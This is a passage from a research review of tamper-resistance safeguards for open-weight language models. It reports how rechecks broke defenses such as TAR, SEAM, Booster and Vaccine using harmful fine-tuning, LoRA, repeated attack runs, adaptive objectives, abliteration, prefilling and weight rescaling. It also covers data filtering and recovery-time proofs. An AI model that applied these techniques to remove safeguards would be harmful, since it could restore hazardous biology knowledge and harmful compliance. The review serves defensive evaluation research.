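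The published result fell within the range of the five runs, so the designers had reported it correctly. They had tested three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. But at two of the three, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The attack became more consistent when Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training program with a widely used public one.

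An attacker can repeat a failed run and keep only the best result. If one run in five succeeds, ten runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. A defense that stops four runs in five therefore gives little protection against someone who can make ten attempts.

TAR was meant mainly to keep a model from answering questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its designers claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested it against 28 attacks. For biology they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The defended model scored about 25% before any attack. For three of the attacks, the designers had reported that two failed completely and one partly restored the model's score, to about 45%.

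Qi and colleagues ran each of these three attacks five times. The published scores again fell within the range of these runs, but the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct model's score.

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights, had already largely undone TAR in its designers' own tests. But only two of the 28 adversaries used LoRA, and the main results table averaged all 28. If 26 attacks left the model at 25% accuracy and two restored it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%, which looks like success even though any attacker who tried LoRA would get the knowledge back. Twenty of the 28 adversaries also used the same kind of training on the same data with different settings, so the testing was less varied than the count suggests.

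Qi and colleagues also found that the first steps of fine-tuning produced enormous gradients. They suspect that TAR sometimes worked because these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke. When they kept the early training stable, the loss fell smoothly and the attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. TAR's resistance may therefore have depended on attackers failing to stabilize early training.

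"On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" credits the teams behind both defenses it tested with early progress. It allows that the methods might improve and says they may still make attacks harder in some cases. Its stated aim is to show how hard these defenses are to evaluate. It recommends narrower claims, like the rating on a burglar-resistant safe, which certifies that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

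This recheck gives the best evidence of failure of the four, though it covers only two defenses. Much of it uses the designers' own models, code and attacks, so nobody can object that the attackers exceeded the claimed threat model.

### Unlearned knowledge that was still there

TAR's designers described it as a form of unlearning, meaning that the model should no longer have the hazardous knowledge. If the knowledge is gone, training on unrelated material can't bring it back. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a TAR model on the biology texts that its designers had wanted it to keep, which should not contain the material it was meant to forget. Its score on hazardous biology largely recovered. A model protected with RepNoise largely went back to giving harmful answers after training on a small set of harmless examples.

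The safeguard in an earlier version of TAR failed even without retraining. The model's score on the biology exam rose from about 25% to above 45% when the testers put the questions in its usual chat format and graded its written answers. TAR's designers asked them to test a newer version, which fixed this problem but also refused to answer harmless biology questions.

Other unlearning methods have similar problems. Che and colleagues undid leading methods with very little fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Łucki and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion to their own. A model's low score on one test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

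### Fifteen defenses surveyed, six attacked

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the designers of all fifteen defenses wrongly assumed an attacker would train only for harmful behavior. A real attacker also wants the model to stay useful and can train for both at once.

The two-weight example shows why this could defeat SEAM. The two gradients, (2, 1) and (−2, 1), add up to (0, 2). A small step against that sum, such as (0, −0.2), lowers both losses by 0.2. The defense had obstructed one downhill path but left this one open. If the gradients were exact opposites, their sum would be zero and this step would not change the weights. Zloczower and colleagues expect an attacker to get around such obstacles, because every defense controls only a small region around the released weights or around one expected path.

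They tested this on six of the fifteen: four anchoring defenses (Booster, VAA, Vaccine and Unlearn-Smooth) and two self-destruction defenses (CTRAP and SDD). For the other nine, the paper gives an argument but no attack results. They write that the same kind of attack covers three of these nine, RepNoise, TAR and SEAM. The paper's notes on computing resources mention runs with SEAM and another defense called MLAC, but it gives no attack results for either.

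The table shows how much the share of harmful answers rose, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell lists the increases for Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in that order, except for Unlearn-Smooth, which was released as only one model.

| Defense | Strategy | Rise under the designers' attack settings | Rise under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Anchoring | 0.16, 0.10, 0.34 | 0.20, 0.31, 0.42 |
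| VAA | Anchoring | 0.57, 0.44, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.24, 0.71 |
| Vaccine | Anchoring | 0.00, 0.03, 0.64 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.71 |
| Unlearn-Smooth | Anchoring | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| CTRAP | Self-destruction | 0.03, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.23, 0.32, 0.38 |
| SDD | Self-destruction | 0.57, 0.69, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.69, 0.69 |

The adaptive attack raised the harmful share by between 0.200 and 0.738. With Unlearn-Smooth excluded, the models' average scores on four tests of general ability changed by between −0.018 and +0.065, so they were about as capable after the attack as before.

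The results in the middle column weaken the paper's main explanation. VAA, SDD and Unlearn-Smooth had already failed when the designers' own attack settings were run on new data. The adaptive attack made a large difference only for CTRAP, and for Vaccine on two of the three models. On Qwen3-8B, it did less damage to VAA than the ordinary attack, and its results varied widely between runs. The adaptive attack also used far more harmful training data than several of the ordinary attacks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new objective from that of the extra data.

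The paper also doesn't show what the same attack would do to an undefended model. Suppose a defended model's share of harmful answers rises by 0.3, from 0.05 to 0.35. The defense prevents about half the harm if an undefended model would reach 0.75, but none if it would reach 0.35. A rise of 0.7 is easier to interpret, because it means that at least 70% of answers were harmful afterward. Vaccine, VAA and SDD clearly failed on both Llama models, while the figures for Booster and CTRAP are consistent with either partial protection or none.

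Unlearn-Smooth was designed to forget hazardous biology, but the test measured answers to general harmful questions. Its score on that test rose by 0.74, the largest rise in the study. Its average capability score also rose by 0.26 during the attack, so the released model must have been badly impaired to begin with. The 0.74 rise is therefore weak evidence about whether the biology knowledge came back.

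A second attack kept the harmful-only objective but changed the training procedure. Zloczower and colleagues report it only against SDD, where it succeeded and raised the harmful share by 0.64 to 0.71. On Llama-3.1-8B, it also lowered average capability by about 0.08.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM were designed to stop attackers from fine-tuning a model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether an attacker needs to fine-tune at all, using two known techniques. In abliteration, the attacker finds an internal signal associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

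Prefilling alone had little effect on the larger models, but abliteration was very effective. For three collections of harmful requests, the table shows the share that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after abliteration.

| Requests | No safeguard added | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

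These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked on it. With one variant chosen in advance, the figures for SEAM were 58%, 84% and 8%. However, trying all 96 variants takes little effort, and ten well-chosen ones did almost as well against SEAM.

Abliteration removed nearly all of SEAM's protection and barely changed the model's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 63.0% to 61.5%. But SEAM's designers had promised that harmful fine-tuning would ruin the model, and abliteration isn't fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues reply that anyone with the weights can use abliteration, and would probably try it before paying for training. SEAM's vulnerability to it is therefore a serious weakness in practice, even if it doesn't refute the original claim.

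TAR kept part of its effect, but how much is uncertain. On HarmBench, the paper reports 33% in its main comparison and 77% in a second table that describes the same full search. On BeaverTails, it reports 26% with one program judging the answers and 83% in a later experiment with another. The undefended model scored 97% on HarmBench, and 85% and 99% in the two BeaverTails experiments, so TAR's scores were lower by 16 to 64 points. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

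Kuo and colleagues also ran an ordinary fine-tuning attack on five defenses, which tests the designers' claims more directly. The attack followed a procedure from Vaccine's designers.

| Defense | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 76.6% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% |
| SEAM | 73.4% |
| Booster | 71.8% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% |
| TAR | 50.4% |

RepNoise, SEAM and Booster ended within five points of the undefended model. For SEAM this isn't conclusive, because Kuo and colleagues don't report how capable the model was after fine-tuning, and SEAM is supposed to reduce that capability. They also trained SEAM themselves, on data that TAR's designers had used.

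The researchers then built a defense against abliteration by simulating the attack during training. Combined with TAR, it cut harmful answers to 43% after fine-tuning and 67% after abliteration. This was the study's best combined result, but it comes from the new defense's own designers.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports almost the same range of results for the same two attacks on the same three collections. It is probably another version of this study, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

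### One attack suite for 21 models

*TamperBench* applies nine types of tampering to every model, as AutoAttack applies four attacks to every image classifier. Unlike AutoAttack, it also searches for good attack settings, running 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack. It scores each tampered model from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. An attack counts only if it lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth.

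Each of the 21 models reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, but only five had special protection against tampering. Those five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each released by the designers of its defense. The undefended Llama model reached 0.88, the version with a defense called CRL reached 0.87, and the version with TAR reached about 0.76.

TAR's advantage again came with a large loss in general performance. Before any attack, it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap was because TAR often failed to answer in the requested format, but more lenient grading raised its score only to 24%. The benefit also depends on the grader. When a second program scored the answers, TAR's average under malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

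The team then rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models, producing another 21 defended models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The last two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10% before any attack. The attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness, but a model this damaged is of little use to an attacker, and no developer would release it. Neither result is a fair test of what the designers proposed, and for CTRL, the team traced the damage to the training data or settings rather than the method itself.

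Some defenses did better against a weaker attacker. *TamperBench* includes a version of the LoRA attack with little training and few harmful examples, which is closer to what several of the designers had in mind. With tuned settings, Booster cut the harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but the score on Llama-3-8B was still 0.41. Under the full attack, every model protected by Booster or a variant of TAR had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82, whether the defense was tuned or not. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could limit its customers to the weaker attack, but a developer who releases weights can't limit how other people fine-tune them.

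Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. In preliminary tests without added defenses, harmful fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so larger models don't seem to resist tampering on their own.

### The weight-level tally

The table below covers twelve defenses meant to survive fine-tuning. It leaves out CRL and three similar methods from *TamperBench* because their designers worked mainly on jailbreaks. Any fine-tuning by someone who has the weights counts as a fair attack, which is harsh on defenses designed for a weaker attacker. Where only the year of publication is known, the table gives the months as a range or an upper limit.

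| Defense | Public | Recheck | Months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 2024 | Dec 2024 | 11 at most | Broken |
| TAR | Aug 2024 | Dec 2024 | 4 | Broken for biology knowledge, weakened for refusals |
| Booster | Sep 2024 | May 2026 | 20 | Broken |
| Vaccine | 2024 | May 2026 | 17 to 28 | Broken on two Llama models |
| VAA | Jun 2025 | May 2026 | 11 | Broken on two Llama models |
| SDD | 2025 | May 2026 | 5 to 16 | Broken |
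| RSN-Tune | 2025 | 2026 | Unknown | Broken, in a rebuilt version |
| CTRAP | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 | Weakened |
| SEAM | May 2025 | May 2026 | None | Unresolved: bypassed without fine-tuning |
| Unlearn-Smooth | Feb 2025 | May 2026 | None | Unresolved: biology knowledge not tested |
| T-Vaccine | Oct 2024 | 2026 | None | Unresolved: rebuilt version impaired before the attack |
| CTRL | May 2024 | 2026 | None | Unresolved: rebuilt version impaired before the attack |

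Seven of the twelve safeguards count as broken, one as weakened and none as held, so 88% of the eight with a clear verdict were broken. On a stricter reading, only five would count as broken. Vaccine would count as weakened, because it kept about 20 points of protection under its designers' own procedure, and RSN-Tune would be unresolved, because its designers had planned for a weaker attacker.

The attackers are more independent than those in the earlier tailored studies, since Nicholas Carlini worked on only one of these rechecks, the one by Qi and colleagues. Two of CRL's designers helped write *TamperBench*, which reports that CRL failed.

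How long a defense lasted again depends mostly on when someone tested it. Five of the seven broken defenses have either a recheck dated 2026 or no earlier test in these studies, and the two that Qi's team examined in 2024 were broken within a year. Five of the fifteen defenses in the survey (Antibody, LoX, AntiDote, KT-IPA and MLAC) have no attack results in any of the four studies.

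## Keeping knowledge out before release, and what can be proved about recovery

The defenses broken in these rechecks were all added to models that had already been trained on ordinary internet text, including hazardous material. A developer can instead remove that material from the training data. Someone with the weights then has to train the model on the subject, which should take more data and training than recovering knowledge already in the weights. In most experiments it does, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. A 2026 proof also shows that missing knowledge cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning.

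### Models that never saw the documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). To filter hazardous biology out of the training data, they had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the main training set. A weaker version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the strong filter would have dropped. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

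Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice exam that TAR's designers had used, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone. They also added a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on that test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

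The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best post-training safeguards. For this test, they compared the filtered models with two versions of circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. They left out TAR because they considered it compute-intensive and fragile.

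Harmless fine-tuning gives the clearest sign that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. Training on Wikipedia text left their scores on hazardous biology unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, much as harmless biology texts had undone TAR.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, noting that the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum includes the exam questions, which an attacker would not need.

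#### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use a fact supplied in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses resisted attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

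O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for one fact in one abstract than for a project that combines many papers. The test did not cover such projects.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. The researchers tested another group's models and found that those trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that precise scientific facts are easy to keep out because they appear in few documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be generally willing to comply with harmful requests. If so, developers can use filtering against hazardous biology, but it doesn't replace training a model to refuse.

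### Filtering single words

If a news story about a war includes two sentences on the spread of a disease, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or drop the whole story. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tries to preserve the neighboring subject of biology. One version let the model read medical tokens but did not train it to predict them. The other version replaced each medical token with a blank marker, which worked better.

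Their main result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. If the filtered model took 7,000 hours of computing to train, an ordinary model would predict medical text equally well after one hour. The 7,000-fold figure describes the model before anyone attacks it.

Token filtering's advantage over document filtering was much smaller when Rathi and Radford tried to teach the models medicine. They counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one, and compared the results with RMU, a post-training method that pushes a model's internal representation of the unwanted subject toward random values. Document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, and replacing medical tokens took 13 times as many. Token filtering therefore took about 9 times as many tokens to undo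 as document filtering, although the gap in compute slowdown had been more than 200-fold. This suggests that a model's apparent ignorance at release is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it needs to recover the knowledge.

Token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, even though the model knew less about medicine. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens replaced refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering did slightly lower scores in biology.

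### Suppressing a subject during training

*DETER* adds active suppression to document filtering, again with medicine as the stand-in. The researchers removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. This crude method tends to damage a model's general abilities when applied after training, but when it is interleaved with training, the ordinary steps may repair the damage.

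They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
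| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05× |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07× |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53× |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36× |

The advantage of suppression grew with each increase in model size, while RMU's stayed about the same. General text prediction hardly got worse. The largest model did worse on biology questions, but the drop was only slightly larger than with filtering alone.

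Suppression looks less impressive on medical exam questions. In the two largest models, it still beat document filtering at the end of a longer attack, but by then token filtering matched it. The 20-fold advantage is therefore specific to predicting PubMed text. It also comes from one pretraining run per model, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's training data.

A side experiment again shows that a model's score at release can mislead. Optimizers keep a running memory of recent gradients, and the researchers tried using one memory for both the ordinary and the suppressing steps. In a 224-million-parameter model, sharing the memory tripled the apparent damage to medical text prediction. Nearly all the extra damage vanished within the first few fine-tuning steps, and the model ended up easier to retrain than one with separate memories.

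### Why 2 million and 300 million tokens are not comparable

Document filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens in *DETER*, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that it still offered resistance after about 300 million. The two results are compatible because the researchers counted different things.

The 300 million figure is the length of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, which went through their documents twice and left the filtered models still resistant. *DETER*'s counts measure how much training a model needs to reach a set threshold. A model that is still short of a high threshold after long training is not necessarily recovering more slowly than one that quickly reaches a low threshold.

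*DETER* set a threshold for recovery that was much easier to reach. The filtered model had to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model does, and a model can make quick progress on that by picking up the vocabulary and phrasing of research papers. It might learn that "randomized" often comes before "controlled trial" without learning what any drug does. O'Brien and colleagues tested specific facts, which a model has to have read somewhere. Their unfiltered model had also trained on 550 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion for the largest one in *DETER*, so their filtered model had more to catch up on.

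The two attacks are closer in size when measured against the original training data. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the model had trained on, and the suppression in *DETER*'s model failed at 0.01%. The compute needed for either attack also depends on the size of the model.

### Recovery time as a mathematical quantity

All of these counts come from particular attacks, and a better attack might need fewer tokens. Rosati and colleagues asked whether a developer could instead prove a minimum recovery time from the fact that the information is missing. They treat recovery as a hitting time, the number of updates until the loss on the harmful task first drops to a threshold ε:

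$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

θ is the released weights, and θₜ is the weights after *t* updates. *A* is the attack, which includes the training method, step size and choice of weights to train. If the loss never gets that low, the hitting time is infinite.

Information here means mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent. If a filter removes every document in a hazardous collection, the weights carry no information about which documents were in it. Perfect unlearning would meet a different condition, in which the model's internal representation carries no information about the correct answers.

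#### A model that knows nothing and recovers in one step

The proof uses a model with a single weight, *a*. For an input *x* of either 1 or −1, the correct answer is *x* and the model outputs *ax*. The developer releases the model with *a* = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input. The mutual information between the outputs and the correct answers is therefore zero, which means nobody could learn anything about the answers from the outputs.

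The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1 therefore moves *a* to 1, where the model answers every question correctly. A guarantee based only on missing information would have to set the same minimum recovery time for every model with zero information. Because this model recovers in one update, that minimum cannot be more than one update.

The model recovers quickly because its input already contains the answer, and training only has to connect that answer to the output. A filtered language model could also learn a hazardous topic quickly if ordinary biology has already taught it most of what the topic requires. In a small experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained a pretrained language model on a news-sorting task it had not been specifically trained for. It reached the required accuracy after about 75 updates, while the same network with random weights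 had not reached it after 1,000.

#### The same model at different speeds

Suppose the model instead has two weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs *abx*, and the attacker trains only *a*. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one step of size 1 is again enough. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.1, the released model gives the same outputs, but each step closes 1% of the remaining gap to the right answer, so the output is only halfway there after 69 steps. With *b* = 0, training *a* has no effect.

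All three versions output 0 for every input, so testing their outputs can't distinguish them. The second is slow only with small steps, and a step 100 times larger fixes it in one update. Real networks have many such pairs of weights, and a developer or an attacker can scale one weight up and the other down without changing any output.

Recovery time can also change while the information in the weights stays the same. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and trains on one harmful example, labeled 1 or −1, and several safe ones, labeled 0. Each update moves the weight halfway to the label. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If three safe examples follow it, the weight ends at 0.0625 or −0.0625. The weight's sign fully reveals the harmful label in both cases, but the weight has further to move to reach that label in the second. When Rosati and colleagues varied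 the position of a block of training data in a small language model, recovery likewise tended to take longer the earlier the block came.

### The filtered models, measured again

Rosati and colleagues then applied this kind of rescaling to two models from *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They fine-tuned each model for one pass over 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, which took 293 updates, and tested it on another 100 held-out questions. The results are averages over three runs, except for the update counts, which are medians.

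| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model and ended well behind it. After a rescaling that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. The unfiltered model had been trained on all the hazardous documents, but it fell behind the filtered model when its learning was slowed.

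Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts" of how the weights were represented. Their data don't support a claim that strong, and later in the paper they limit the conclusion to these runs and this training budget. They never tried to speed up the unfiltered model. If rescaling would help it too, the filtered model could fall behind again, since an attacker would use the fastest version of each. The filtered model also stayed six points lower on the held-back questions, although with only 100 questions a gap of that size could easily be chance.

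The attacks also differed. O'Brien and colleagues trained on documents for thousands of steps and tested on questions with the obvious shortcuts removed. Rosati and colleagues trained briefly on the exam itself and drew from all 1,273 questions, including the guessable ones. A model that learned only to pick the longest answer would score about 46%, roughly what the filtered model scored before rescaling. Some of the recovery in the table may therefore come from better guessing rather than knowledge of the subject.

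The new measurements show that a difference in learning speed under one fixed attack can come from how the weights are scaled rather than from missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other kinds of tampering might work better than theirs. Running their full attack on the fastest-learning version available of each model would test how much of the advantage comes from missing knowledge.

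### Making a model slow on purpose

If rescaling can make a model slow to train, a developer could rescale it deliberately before release. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a defense called SpecDef. The defense relies on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change.

Suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*, and its loss is ½(100*u*² + *v*²). The loss is shaped like a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. With a step size above 0.02, each update overshoots and leaves *u* further from zero. With a step size of 0.01, *u* reaches zero in one step, but *v* moves only 1% of the way to zero per step. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a single step of size 1 would bring both weights to zero.

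For well-behaved losses, the number of steps that guarantees success with the best method that uses only gradients is

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

where *L* is the greatest curvature, the term between the bars is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's goal, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. Quadrupling the curvature roughly doubles the number of steps. The formula describes the worst case, however. In the valley, an attacker who only needed to change *u* would finish in one step despite the high curvature.

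SpecDef stretches some of the model's weight matrices and inserts layers that cancel the stretching, so the outputs stay the same while the curvature rises. Processing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds. The designers prove that this slows training by people who are not trying to get around it, so it might help against accidental misuse.

They also prove that an attacker who knows enough about the method can defeat it by restoring fast training, though the model then grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The result covers a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training, and they conclude that later work will need a different principle. In the information paper, Rosati and colleagues also cite a July 2026 follow-up on curvature control, which they say offers guarantees under specified assumptions about the attack.

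Even ordinary changes in step size can greatly change the result. In tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, a Llama model protected with TAR scored only 31% on hazardous biology after 510 steps at the smallest step size tested, but reached 62% in about 66 steps at the largest.

### Definitions borrowed from cryptography

Cryptographers define security as a game with exact rules, and a scheme is secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible chance of winning. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines such games for schemes that transform a model's weights before release. These schemes aim to let people run the model without obtaining the original weights.

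In the first game, the adversary receives the transformed weights and wins by recovering the originals. In the second, the released version is deliberately slow, and the adversary wins by producing the same outputs with less computation. In the third, the adversary sees two sets of original weights and one transformed set, and wins by identifying which original was transformed. Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme secure in either the second or third game is also secure in the first, under some assumptions about how much computation is required.

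Yang and colleagues then examined TaylorMLP, a published scheme that releases the coefficients of a mathematical series in place of some weights and makes the model up to eight times slower. Its designers had given only informal arguments for its security. Yang and colleagues extracted the original parameters, so the scheme fails even the easiest of the three games to defend.

None of these games covers tampering, because someone who fine-tunes the released version into a harmful model has not recovered the original weights, made the model faster or identified where it came from. But the format would suit tamper resistance. The adversary would receive the weights and a fixed budget, and would win if the altered model readily produced harmful output and remained generally capable, the two conditions that Zloczower and colleagues set.

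### What a proof would have to cover

The proof for randomized smoothing could ignore how an attacker finds an altered picture, because the threat model limits the size of the change. A weight holder can change the weights by any amount and is limited only by cost. A proof of tamper resistance therefore has to bound what an attack can achieve for a given cost. In the terms Rosati and colleagues use, a guaranteed minimum *B* must satisfy

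$$B \le \inf_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of permitted attacks and "inf" picks out the fastest. If 𝒜 contains only one training method with one step size, *B* might be large and mean little, as in the two-weight model with *b* = 0.1. If attackers may rescale the weights first, *B* has to hold for the fastest version they can reach, and the proof has to say how it counts the cost of getting there.

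The bound also has to hold throughout the attack. A network's response to further training changes as it learns, so a measurement taken at release is not enough. Rosati and colleagues prove how many updates are sufficient for recovery in ordinary networks, but a defender needs to know how many are necessary, which is harder to prove.

A proven limit on fine-tuning alone would not rule out other attacks. Abliteration bypassed SEAM without training, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions when the prompt contained the facts. The proof would need to cover such methods or explicitly exclude them. It would also need to specify what data the attacker has and how capable the altered model must remain.

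Any such guarantee is limited because a weight holder can always discard the released weights and train a new model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers with the resources to do this, along with those who train a new model on the released one's outputs. Without that exclusion, a proof could show at most that tampering takes as many resources as building the harmful model without the released weights.

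## When a safeguard that only raises cost counts as broken

*DETER* aims only to make misuse more costly. Whether such a safeguard counts as broken depends on how much it cost to remove and what threshold the evaluator sets, so removal alone doesn't show that it failed.

### Four places to draw the line

Suppose a safeguard's designers claim it withstands $1,000 of fine-tuning, and someone removes it for $3,000. Suppose also that an equally capable model with no safeguard costs $500 to set up.

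| The safeguard is broken if an attack succeeds... | Verdict |
|---|---|
| at any cost | Broken |
| within the designers' stated budget of $1,000 | Not broken |
| below a fixed limit, such as $10,000 | Broken |
| for less than the attacker's best alternative, $500 | Not broken |

Treating a safeguard as broken after any successful attack suits what Qi and colleagues call worst-case security, in which the developer wants to stop every adversary because a single success could do critical harm. But this standard doesn't distinguish between a safeguard that costs $1 to remove and one that costs $10 million to remove.

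Testing a safeguard against the attack budget its designers said it would withstand is the fairest test of their claim, though they can pass by claiming very little. A fixed limit on the attacker's budget treats all safeguards alike, but somebody has to choose the figure, and attacks get cheaper as hardware improves.

Under the best-alternative criterion, "not broken" can be bad news. An attacker pays whichever cost is lower:

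$$C_{\text{attacker}} = \min(C_{\text{removal}},\, C_{\text{alternative}})$$

In the example, the attacker spends $500 on the unprotected model and never tries to remove the safeguard, so raising the removal cost from $3,000 to $30,000 would not affect the attack.

### What the rating on a safe specifies

Qi and colleagues recommend TL-15, a 15-minute burglary rating for safes, as an example to follow. Testers can disprove the rating by opening the safe in 10 minutes, but not by opening it in 20. A similar rating for model weights would have to specify the permitted methods, data, computing budget and number of attempts, and how capable the model must remain.

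*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, claims that adversaries cannot remove the safeguard "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". The claim doesn't specify whether attackers may use LoRA, which had largely undone TAR in its designers' own tests. Qi and colleagues argue that if LoRA is allowed, that result counts as a security failure. They want designers to list the tools attackers may use and then search that whole space for attacks that work.

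Safes are an imperfect comparison. Delaying a burglar by fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police, and a burglar who opens one safe still has to open the next. Someone who has a model's weights works on a private copy with no alarm and, after removing the safeguard, can share that copy with everyone else.

### How measures of cost can mislead

Tamper resistance is most often measured by the number of fine-tuning steps a defense withstands. *TamperBench*, citing a review by Casper and colleagues, says that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses withstand several hundred.

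The number of examples in a step varies, though. Qi and colleagues attacked TAR for 1,000 steps with up to 64 examples in each, or up to 64,000 in total. An attack of 500 steps with 8 examples in each uses only 4,000, so an attack with half as many steps can use a sixteenth as much data. Counting tokens avoids this problem but ignores model size, and processing a token takes about 100 times as much computation in a model 100 times larger.

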